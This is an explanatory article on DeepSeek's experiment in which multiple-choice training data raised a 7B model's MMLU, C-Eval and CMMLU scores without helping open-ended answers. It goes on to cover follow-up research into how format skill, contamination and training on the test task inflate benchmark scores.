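# DeepSeek's finding that multiple-choice training data raises MMLU scores without improving open-ended answers

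## How multiple-choice tests came to measure language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure much of their progress with multiple-choice exams. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), and people often take a high MMLU score as a sign of broad knowledge. In late 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek found reason to doubt this when it added 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions to a chat model's training data. The model's scores on MMLU and two Chinese exams rose by 11 to 24 points, but its results on tests in other formats did not improve. The meaning of this result depends on how developers train such models and how the exams turn a model's output into a score.

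Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it a vast body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. When given a question, a base model continues the text plausibly, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with a second question, as on an exam sheet.

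A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to answer users. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, or teach it to apply facts from its earlier training in a new setting. These two effects are hard to distinguish by looking only at the model's answers.

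### MMLU and its Chinese counterparts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Models were reaching human-level scores on new language tests within about a year, and the researchers wanted a harder, broader test. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. People without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, while the versions with 13 billion or fewer scored at chance level.

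The multiple-choice format was a compromise. Some researchers at the time thought the future of testing lay in the text that models write, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered such text "notoriously difficult to evaluate", with no standard metric. A computer can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing each letter with the correct one, so it can mark thousands at little cost and without human judgment. The result is a single percentage, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has explained MMLU's wide use by that single accuracy score.

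Chinese developers needed their own equivalent of MMLU, because a translation would have left out most of what their users care about, such as Chinese law and history. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced 13,948 Chinese exam questions in 52 disciplines, at four levels from middle school to professional qualifications. Each question has four options, as in MMLU. The team chose this format because it considered accuracy a clearly defined metric and multiple-choice questions a simple but good proxy for a model's advanced abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model they tested that averaged more than 60%.

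Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created the other Chinese exam, CMMLU. It has 11,528 four-option questions in 67 subjects, including some rarely found in standard exams, such as Chinese food culture and driving rules. Four annotators, paid 50 yuan an hour, gathered the questions in around 250 hours, which suggests that such a test is cheap to build as well as to mark.

### One question, scored three ways

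Take an invented exam question: which metal is liquid at room temperature? The options are A. zinc, B. mercury, C. tin and D. silver.

In the multiple-choice format, the model receives the question with all four lettered options, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". On MMLU, the prompt often opens with up to five solved questions from the same subject, which show the model the expected form of answer. The model then assigns a probability to each of the tokens A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its choice. The word "mercury" is not scored directly. Where a company did not disclose its model's probabilities, Li and colleagues let the model write freely and used a program to extract the letter from the text.

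Cloze scoring keeps the options out of the prompt. The evaluator attaches each candidate to the question in turn and reads off how probable the model finds "zinc", "mercury", "tin" and "silver" as continuations. The most probable one counts as the model's answer. There is a complication, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many factors below one, and short answers therefore start with an advantage. Evaluators correct for this in several ways, which Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, set side by side. Write P(a|q) for the probability of answer a after question q. One common correction divides the logarithm by the answer's length:

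ln P(a|q) / (number of characters in a)

Another compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", here called u, so that a rare word does not lose merely for being rare:

ln [P(a|q) / P(a|u)]

The corrections can select different answers. Cloze scoring also fails on options such as "none of the above", which mean nothing unless the model sees the other options. A four-option question takes four runs of the model, or eight with the second correction, while the lettered version takes one. Evaluators accept these drawbacks because the method suits base models, whose natural task is to continue a text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, still uses cloze scoring for base models and written answers for chat models.

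Open-ended questions are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. If a model is asked "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?", "mercury" and "quicksilver" are both right, but a program that searches for the word "mercury" would mark the second wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as deciding whether an answer belongs to the set of correct answers, which for most questions nobody can write out in full. Multiple choice reduces that set to one listed option. They propose instead that a second language model compare the written answer with a reference answer. This works well with recent models, but by their account it would have been much less convincing in 2023.

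Trivia questions avoid some of the trouble because the answer is usually a name, place or date, which a short list of accepted spellings can cover. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. The researchers built it as a reading test and supplied about six documents per question in which a system could look for the answer. Developers of language models often leave out the documents, so that it tests which facts the model learned in training. DeepSeek used TriviaQA and ChineseQA, its in-house Chinese test, for open-ended questions.

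### Knowing the answer and missing the letter

Suppose a model always answers "mercury" to the open-ended version of a question. On the multiple-choice version, it must also find mercury in the list and produce the letter beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this ability symbol binding. Format skill is a plainer name for the ability to turn a known answer into the right letter.

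GPT-3 had little ability to link each letter to the option it stood for. In one of Robinson and colleagues' examples, the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, and GPT-3 put its highest probability on A, pizza. When the researchers reversed the order, it still put its highest probability on A, which now stood for French beans. They measured this ability by presenting each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and recording how often the model chose its most frequent answer. With four options, a model that always chooses the same letter gets 25%, and one that follows the content perfectly gets 100%, even if its answers are wrong. Codex and the larger InstructGPT, two models that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-3, were roughly twice as consistent as GPT-3.

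The effect on test scores was large. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the most favourable cloze correction and only 41.4% with lettered options. Codex scored 65.6% and 83.0% respectively. The gap between the models was therefore 8 points with cloze scoring and 42 points with letters. Skill with the lettered format may not explain all of the larger gap, because Codex's training on computer code may have improved it in other ways, and cloze scoring tends to understate strong models' abilities. But GPT-3 very likely knew more science than its lettered score suggests, since it scored 16 points higher with cloze scoring.

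Gu and colleagues scored OLMo-7B-0424, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU both ways throughout its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, the lettered score stayed at chance, while cloze scoring already detected some knowledge. The lettered score then climbed and overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. Anyone who had looked only at the lettered score would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the 57 subjects during those first 400 billion tokens.

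In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify two small chat models' choices from their internal activity, then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the classifiers could recover the position of the winning option but not its letter. They could recover the letter only near the point where the model had to answer. The models apparently choose the content first and attach the letter afterwards, and errors can occur at either step.

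Lettered options can inflate a model's score as well as lower it. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it still scored 39% on MMLU. It seems that wrong options often look different from right ones, which gives a model a clue it wouldn't have on an open-ended question.

### Contamination, training on the test task and learning

An exam score can rise for several reasons, and the discussion of DeepSeek's result depends on distinguishing them. One is contamination, the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in the training data. If the training data contains the mercury question and its answer, the model can answer from recall. Close paraphrases distort the score as much as exact copies do, which is why *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for both.

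All three teams worried about contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 did best in the subjects whose questions were most predictable to it, as it would if it had memorised them, and found no such pattern. Huang and colleagues used mock exams and small local exams for C-Eval because national exams circulate widely online, and they keep the answers to its test questions private. Li and colleagues took more than 80% of their questions from PDF files, which are less likely to end up in training data as clean text, but they then published all of CMMLU, including the answers.

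These precautions do not stop a developer from training on other questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for practices that bring knowledge of the evaluation into training, such as training on a thousand four-option chemistry questions, none of them from the exam. They do not regard this as cheating, because developers want their models to answer questions and training on questions is a reasonable way to achieve that. It becomes a problem when someone compares two models that have had different amounts of such training.

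In MMLU's first results, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, five points above a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning helps, but their figures do not show whether it added knowledge or gave the model practice with questions.

A model that has learned some of the facts and methods of a subject, such as chemistry, should do better on questions about it in any format. In practice, learning the subject is hard to separate from training on the test task, because a practice question with its answer also states a fact. Twenty questions about metals, for example, also teach the model a little about metals. To find out what the model gained from them, one has to test it in a format it did not practise.

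Hendrycks and colleagues expected models to gain knowledge mainly from reading. They gave the example of law, where one American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes but fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available, and nobody could plausibly learn all of law from so few questions. They also saw an advantage in a test whose format differed from pretraining text, because a model could not then succeed by picking up quirks of the test's own training set. Both points assume that developers will not collect millions of practice questions.

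Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that they might. It is usually worded as "a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure", though this wording is later than the economist Charles Goodhart's own 1975 remark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the law among the standard complaints against tests on which developers compete. The law does not specify how a measure will fail, but simple arithmetic shows one way a multiple-choice exam can.

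Let k be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, and b the share of those known answers that it manages to turn into the right letter. On everything else it guesses, or falls back on a favourite letter, and either habit earns about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. Its expected score is then

kb + (1 − kb)/4

A model that knows half the answers (k = 0.5) and binds 40% of those to the correct letter (b = 0.4) would score 40%. If training on exam questions raised b to 1 and taught the model nothing else, its score would rise 22.5 points to 62.5%, while its score on an open-ended test of the same questions would stay at 50%. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores partial knowledge and hints in the options, but it shows that a score that depends on both knowledge and format skill can rise through format skill alone. The possible gain depends on what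 the model already knows. A model that knows none of the answers stays at 25% however well it binds answers to letters, so format practice helps most when a model knows many answers but binds few of them correctly.

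## DeepSeek's experiment of late 2023

At the end of November 2023, DeepSeek opened a public repository for DeepSeek LLM, a family of language models with 7 billion (7B) and 67 billion (67B) parameters. Each size came as a base model and a chat model. In the repository's README, DeepSeek (2023) described the experiment in a short passage on multiple-choice exams. The account below rests on that README and on later work that discusses the experiment, rather than on the technical report DeepSeek issued in January 2024.

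DeepSeek compared its 7B chat model with a version also trained on 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions. It had collected the questions from the web and removed those that duplicated questions in C-Eval's validation set or CMMLU's test set. The README does not specify when in training the model saw them. *DeepSeek Core Readings 1*, the blogger 152334h's notes on the January report, places them in the fine-tuning data. The ordinary fine-tuning set held about 1.5 million examples, roughly one for every thirteen added questions.

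| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 49.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| 7B chat with 20 million questions | 60.9 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| 67B chat | 71.1 | 65.2 | 67.8 |

The gains were 11.5, 24.3 and 24.1 points. The fine-tuning that turned the 7B base model into the ordinary chat model had raised the same three scores by only 1.2, 2.0 and 2.5 points.

The altered 7B model also beat the 67B chat model by about 6 points on each Chinese test, though it stayed 10 points behind on MMLU. Its Chinese scores were higher than those GPT-4 had earned earlier that year, when Huang and colleagues measured 68.7% on C-Eval and Li and colleagues measured 71.0% on CMMLU. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, nothing in DeepSeek's other tests suggested that the model knew more than GPT-4 across dozens of Chinese exam subjects, which would have been remarkable for a 7B model in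 2023.

### Why DeepSeek left the questions out

DeepSeek reported that the added questions did not improve the model's performance on knowledge tests in other formats. It limited this claim to "the 7B setting", did not name the tests in that passage and gave no scores for them. TriviaQA and ChineseQA are the most likely candidates, since they are the open-ended knowledge tests in the README's results. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the January report as showing that TriviaQA performance stayed unchanged.

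Without the figures, it is hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek meant "did not improve". Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the 7B model's TriviaQA score from 59.7 to 57.9 and its ChineseQA score from 78.0 to 75.0. According to 152334h, DeepSeek attributed such differences between its base and chat models on several tests to answer format rather than to knowledge gained or lost. DeepSeek might therefore have counted a change of two or three points in the experiment as no change.

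DeepSeek kept multiple-choice questions out of both pre-training and fine-tuning because "it would lead to overfitting on benchmarks". Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. DeepSeek used the word more loosely, because the model it trained on multiple-choice questions did well on exam questions that were, as far as the company could tell, new to it, but did not improve at open-ended answers.

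In a separate trial that 152334h describes, DeepSeek added about 5 million instructions, about 4 million of them multiple-choice questions, to the last tenth of pre-training. Benchmark results were about the same as when it added them after pre-training. A developer could therefore have included such questions in a base model's training data, where users would be less likely to suspect them.

DeepSeek accepted some kinds of training that raise test scores. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, from 17.4 to 62.6, and by 152334h's breakdown more than a third of the fine-tuning examples were mathematical. DeepSeek kept those examples. The company seems to have cared whether a gain carried over to other tests. It had checked this for maths by giving its 67B chat model a Hungarian national high-school exam, marking the answers by hand and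 reporting a score of 65. It had chosen this and other new tests to address contamination and tuning for particular test sets. The README gives no results on these tests for the model trained on the added multiple-choice questions.

### How much format skill could explain

The obvious explanation for DeepSeek's result is that the model got better at the multiple-choice format rather than gaining knowledge. This assumes that the model saw lettered options, which DeepSeek does not state in its README. Independent scores suggest that it did. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's base models on MMLU. The 7B model scored 49.3 with lettered options and 43.1 with cloze scoring, and the 67B model scored 71.7 and 54.8, respectively. DeepSeek's own figures, 48.2 for the 7B model and 71.3 for the 67B model, are close to the scores with lettered options.

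The earlier formula, in which a model knows a share k of the answers and turns a share b of those into the right letter, gives a rough check on this explanation. Working backwards from a score yields the product of the two:

kb = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

The results below are an illustration and not a measurement of what the model knew.

| Test | kb before | kb after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.325 | 0.479 | 1.47 |
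| C-Eval | 0.293 | 0.617 | 2.10 |
| CMMLU | 0.329 | 0.651 | 1.98 |

If the questions taught the model only format skill, k stayed the same and each ratio equals the growth in b. A single format skill used on all three exams would have grown by the same factor on each, but the ratios differ. If b had grown only 1.47-fold on the Chinese tests too, C-Eval would have reached about 57 and CMMLU about 61, so 12 to 14 points on each need some other explanation.

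If format skill explains the whole gain, the unaltered model must already have had the knowledge to answer at least 62% of C-Eval's questions and 65% of CMMLU's, because b cannot exceed 1, and must have chosen the wrong letter on about half of those. That is possible, since GPT-3 had similar trouble with letters. But GPT-3 scored much better on science questions without the letters (cloze scoring), whereas DeepSeek's 7B base model scored six points worse on MMLU without them. This is only weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because cloze scoring tends to understate a model's knowledge and the comparison covers only the English test.

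The formula leaves out partial knowledge and hints in the options, either of which can help a model guess. If they raised the success rate of guesses to one in three, the ratios would be 1.72, 2.78 and 2.47, which are still unequal. The formula also assumes that the ordinary chat model always answered with a letter. If it sometimes gave a reply that a grader could not use, multiple-choice training could have raised its score just by teaching it to answer with a letter.

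Chance probably explains little of the pattern. If DeepSeek scored C-Eval on the 1,346 validation questions, the ratio of 2.10 has a standard error of roughly 0.14. An error of that size could explain the difference between the two Chinese tests, but not the gap between them and MMLU.

### What else the questions may have taught

All the added questions were in Chinese, and a model that has practised the multiple-choice format in Chinese may carry only part of that skill over to English. If so, the whole gain could still come from skill with the format.

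The questions may also have taught exam content. C-Eval covers subjects such as tax accounting and Chinese law, and CMMLU covers Chinese driving rules. Twenty million Chinese exam questions very likely touch on most of this. Some of the content, such as physics and medicine, also appears in MMLU and could have contributed to the English gain. DeepSeek's finding on open-ended tests does not rule this out, because those tests cover other material. For example, learning tax accounting from practice questions would improve a model's C-Eval score without helping it answer trivia.

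Near copies of the test questions may have remained too. C-Eval's main source was mock exams publicly available online. DeepSeek also gathered its questions from the web, and its collection was more than a thousand times the size of C-Eval. Chinese exam collections do share questions. Li and colleagues compared CMMLU with C-Eval, ignoring punctuation and the order of the options, and found 74 identical questions, plus another 158 in M3KE, a third Chinese exam collection. Their method counted only exact matches, so it would have missed near copies.

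DeepSeek removed duplicates but did not explain how it identified them. For its pre-training text it used MinHash, which finds documents with many fragments in common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that such techniques catch few reworded copies. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems equivalent to those in two programming tests, then ran standard removal methods on the matches. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and a filter based on MinHash removed less than 0.1%.

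They also fine-tuned models on copies of half of a test's questions. Scores on the other half rose by up to 22 points, while scores on related tests mostly did not improve. This resembles DeepSeek's pattern and means that training on near copies of some questions can raise a score on the rest. The comparison is limited, though, because the tests involved programming and reasoning puzzles, where a model can learn a method from one solved problem and use it on the next. Training on a leaked question about driving rules probably helps less with other questions about driving rules.

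The README also does not specify whether DeepSeek took its C-Eval scores from the validation set or the test set, which has 12,342 questions whose answers Huang and colleagues keep private. For C-Eval, DeepSeek mentioned removing only duplicates of the validation set, which would be the right precaution if the scores came from that set.

For MMLU, DeepSeek did not mention removing duplicates. The added questions were in Chinese and MMLU is in English, but training on a translated test set can still raise scores on the original. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on a Chinese translation of MMLU's test set. Their English MMLU scores rose from 63.8 to 71.1 and from 60.1 to 67.9. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, did the same with Arabic translations and four models, and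 the English scores rose by 3 to 11 points. Their baseline models had already trained on English multiple-choice questions, so general practice with the format is unlikely to account for the difference.

Even so, translated copies are unlikely to be the main cause of DeepSeek's 11.5-point gain on MMLU. Both teams deliberately exposed their models to translations of a whole test, and the Chinese translation raised scores by only 7 to 8 points. A few translated questions scattered among 20 million others should raise them much less.

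### Limits of the design

DeepSeek reported the experiment at one model size. The result might well be different for its 67B model, which had less room to improve on all three exams and may already have been better at matching answers to letters. The README also reports no repeat runs. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of a 24-point gain, but it could mask a small real change in the other scores, which DeepSeek said did not improve.

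Outsiders cannot settle these points because DeepSeek released neither the 20 million questions nor the model trained on them. If both were available, researchers could search the questions for near copies of benchmark items and test the model on new questions. They could also score it on MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU without the lettered options to see how much of the gain remained.

The experiment also lacked a version of the model trained on the same material written as ordinary prose. Comparing the two versions would have helped to separate knowledge of the material from skill at the multiple-choice format. The extra data changed the facts in the training set, their format and the amount of training all at once.

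The main limitation is the choice of open-ended tests. An unchanged score on trivia shows that the model did not become more knowledgeable in general, but it may still have learned something about the exam subjects. Ruling that out would require asking the same exam questions with and without their options, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) later did.

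### From a README to a standard example

These qualifications became less visible as other researchers took up the result. By April 2024, Huang, Zhang and colleagues were using the result to illustrate how a benchmark score can stop reflecting ability. The four researchers, three of whom had helped to create C-Eval, were studying whether models that compress text well also do well on tests. They found a close, nearly linear relationship across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. The study needed scores that developers had not inflated. Their first example of an inflated score was DeepSeek's gain of more than 10 points on MMLU while its TriviaQA score stayed the same, and they cited Goodhart's law in a footnote.

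They summarize the result as a general lesson about multiple-choice training data, without mentioning that it came from a single 7B chat model or that the questions were Chinese. In an appendix, they go further and say there were no gains on tasks outside the multiple-choice format, but DeepSeek's claim was about knowledge tests at one model size.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also acted on the lesson by scoring MMLU cloze-style in their main analysis, to reduce the effect of skill with lettered options. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, 01.AI's Yi-34B and Meta's Llama-2-70B were almost level with cloze scoring, at 54.5, 55.0 and 54.6, but with lettered options they scored 77.4, 76.4 and 69.4. The lettered scores also correlated much less closely with text compression, and the researchers took the large increases for the Qwen and Yi models as a sign of possible overfitting.

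A wide gap between a model's scores with and without lettered options is weak evidence that its developer trained it on exam questions. DeepSeek's 67B base model gained 16.9 points from the lettered options, more than Llama-2-70B did, even though DeepSeek had decided against adding multiple-choice data to its training.

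## Tests in 2024 and 2025 of what a higher MMLU score means

DeepSeek's experiment covered one model, and most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders could not tell how many other models owed part of their scores to training on exam-style questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this without access to developers' data by training 56 base models on the same practice questions and checking which ones improved. The 56 included models from the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families but none from DeepSeek. They released the study in July 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

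### The lead of newer models

The researchers divided the models into those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could prepare a model for tests. Alibaba, for example, mixed instruction data into Qwen's pre-training, and Meta chose Llama 3's mix of pre-training text after extensive trials on benchmarks.

Newer models often get more training, so the team compared models at equal training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this measure, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, used a similar amount, about 8.4 × 10²³.

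They then fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its compute, and r is the score from pure guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Accuracy stays at r until compute passes a threshold c, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. Subtracting an older model's score from that of a newer model with the same compute leaves only θ and noise, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

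Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated θ, the newer models' lead over older ones, at 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, the elementary maths test. Both leads were statistically significant even though the team treated each model family as one group, because models in a family share much of their training data. Moving the date that divides older from newer models to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

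Splitting the models by language gave similar results. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. The two splits overlap, but several of the bilingual models, such as Baichuan and InternLM, date from before November 2023.

### The same practice for every model

The researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions that accompany MMLU but come from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems. They ran each model through its set three times.

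Afterwards the newer models scored about half a point lower than the older ones on MMLU. The difference on GSM8K was also about half a point, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had caught up, some rising more than ten points from chance level, while the newer ones gained little. The bilingual models' lead also shrank to a small, non-significant difference.

If newer models had led because they had seen MMLU's own questions, or because they knew far more about its 57 subjects, practice on other questions should not have closed the gap. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that the practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. These could hardly have taught the older models much law or medicine.

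Fine-tuning might instead have held the newer models back. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models lost accuracy at the standard rate, so the team used a rate ten times lower for them. To test whether the choice of learning rates had produced the tie, they gave every newer model the rate that led to its best MMLU score and left the older models' rates unchanged. The older models had led by half a point. Now the newer models led by half a point, and the difference was still not significant.

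The next experiment used only older models. The team compared them with copies trained once on the practice questions. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups then received the full practice training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

They also trained a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones using only compute and MMLU score. It was right 64.6% of the time, but only 52.2% after the older models had been trained on 64,000 practice questions, where guessing gives 50%. Training on practice questions is therefore enough to produce a lead of the observed size, though this experiment alone does not establish that the newer models got their lead that way.

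EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on a curated collection of texts unlikely to contain many exam questions. All of them, up to 12 billion parameters, scored at chance on MMLU. After the practice, their scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Across the older models, the compute needed to score above chance fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. It seems that many of these models could already answer some of the questions but could not give the answers as letters, as with the OLMo model whose lettered score stayed at chance early in training.

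### The same questions with and without letters

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a test that changes only the question format is useful. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both offer four possible answers per question, but evaluators usually score them cloze-style, without showing the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored them that way and then with lettered options. They also scored MMLU without its letters.

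The table gives the average gap, in points, between newer and older models at equal compute. Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Test | Cloze scoring | Lettered options | Lettered options, after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only when the answer options had letters, and on MMLU their lead disappeared when the letters were removed. Greater knowledge of the subjects is a poor explanation for this lead, because the questions and models were the same in both formats and that knowledge should help in either.

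Contamination is a poor explanation too. A model that had memorised the text of the right answers would assign that text a higher probability and do better under cloze scoring. Memorising only the answer key, for example that a certain question goes with B, would not explain why the older models caught up on HellaSwag after training on other questions, which could not have given them its key. Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose creators restrict access to limit leaks, are further evidence against contamination. Newer models led there as well, and the gap vanished after the multiple-choice training.

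These results are averages, so individual models may have seen some of the test questions. Cloze scoring tends to understate what strong models know, so it could also hide a modest difference. Even so, together with the fine-tuning results, this is strong evidence that skill with the multiple-choice format produced most of the MMLU lead.

### How models find the letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested how well models handle the multiple-choice format, using a task that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow and asks what colour corn is. Every model they tested could write "yellow", but some could not reliably give the right letter when the prompt listed four lettered colours.

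To find which layers determine the letter a model chooses, the researchers ran it on a question whose correct answer was A, then reordered the options so that the answer was B and ran it again. They copied the model's internal state at one layer from the second run into the first and checked whether the output changed from A to B. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat model with 32 layers, copying layer 24 was enough to switch the answer. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter already chosen. The crucial layers differed between models, but within a model they were largely the same for the colour task, HellaSwag and MMLU. This overlap is what one would expect if skill with the multiple-choice format is separate from knowledge of a subject.

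Training on multiple-choice questions makes a model better at answering them, but the model can still favor certain answer positions. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU's training questions, after which it scored 54.6% on the test. When they moved every correct answer to position A, the score rose to 65.7%. With every correct answer at B, it fell to 45.6%. The average over all four positions is 54.4%, close to the ordinary score, so the bias can't be detected from that score alone. The 13B version did best when the answer was B.

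Xue and colleagues also used Robinson and colleagues' measure of consistency. The fine-tuned 7B model scored 79% and the 13B model about 81%. Adding wrong pairs of letters and options to the training, as examples to avoid, cut the average shift in the 7B model's score from 7.7 to 2.7 points.

So the format skill b in the earlier formula stays below 1 even after practice. Fine-tuning every model can still make a comparison fair if b is then about equal in all of them. The similar figures for the two Llama models are encouraging, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure b in their 56 models.

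### What equal scores can hide

Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the newer models' earlier training taught them only the format. That training may also have taught them something that the older models later learned from the practice set. This is unlikely to matter much on MMLU, because the reading-comprehension questions used for practice contain little of the exam's content, and the cloze results support the same conclusion. But it is a serious possibility on GSM8K, because practising on 600,000 problems can improve a model's ability to do maths.

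The researchers' causal argument depends on two assumptions: that a model that has already practiced a lot gains nothing from more practice, and that fine-tuning after pre-training has much the same effect as mixing similar material into pre-training. On these assumptions, they estimated that the newer models' lead on MMLU, excluding the effect of test practice, was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of about one point. On GSM8K the estimate was zero with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a real advantage of 6 points.

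Comparing models at equal training compute may hide some progress. Many newer models are small for the amount of text they are trained on, and standard scaling laws predict that such a model will do slightly worse than a better-proportioned one trained with the same compute. Yet Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, and it takes far less compute to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

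The practice reduced the newer models' lead on two harder tests, but the lead remained statistically significant on both. It fell by 19% on MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The team suspected that practice with mostly four-option questions had not prepared models to answer with letters such as G. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but the 1.6 points could also be a small real improvement.

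The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the latest dated from mid-2024. The team found the same pattern, with a smaller initial gap, in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, which is relevant because DeepSeek had trained a chat model. New tests are needed before applying the results to much stronger models. A model that always finds the right letter cannot get better at the format, and many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested already scored at or near 100% on the colour task.

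### Equalising practice or abstaining from it

The adjustment changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. Models moved an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, with a maximum of 16, and an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, with a maximum of 21.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They think nobody can reliably detect it and competition will keep encouraging it. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone do so rather than banning it. The researchers likewise propose that evaluators give every model the same training on the test task before comparing them.

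DeepSeek chose not to train on multiple-choice data, which keeps its scores more informative but puts it at a disadvantage in any ranking where other companies do. Giving every model the same practice before testing would remove most of that disadvantage. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which developers can spend resources on raising their benchmark scores. Under ordinary testing, the developers never reach a stable outcome, because one of them can always gain by changing its effort. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is a single stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

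Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the proposal on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, not including MMLU. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from about 76%.

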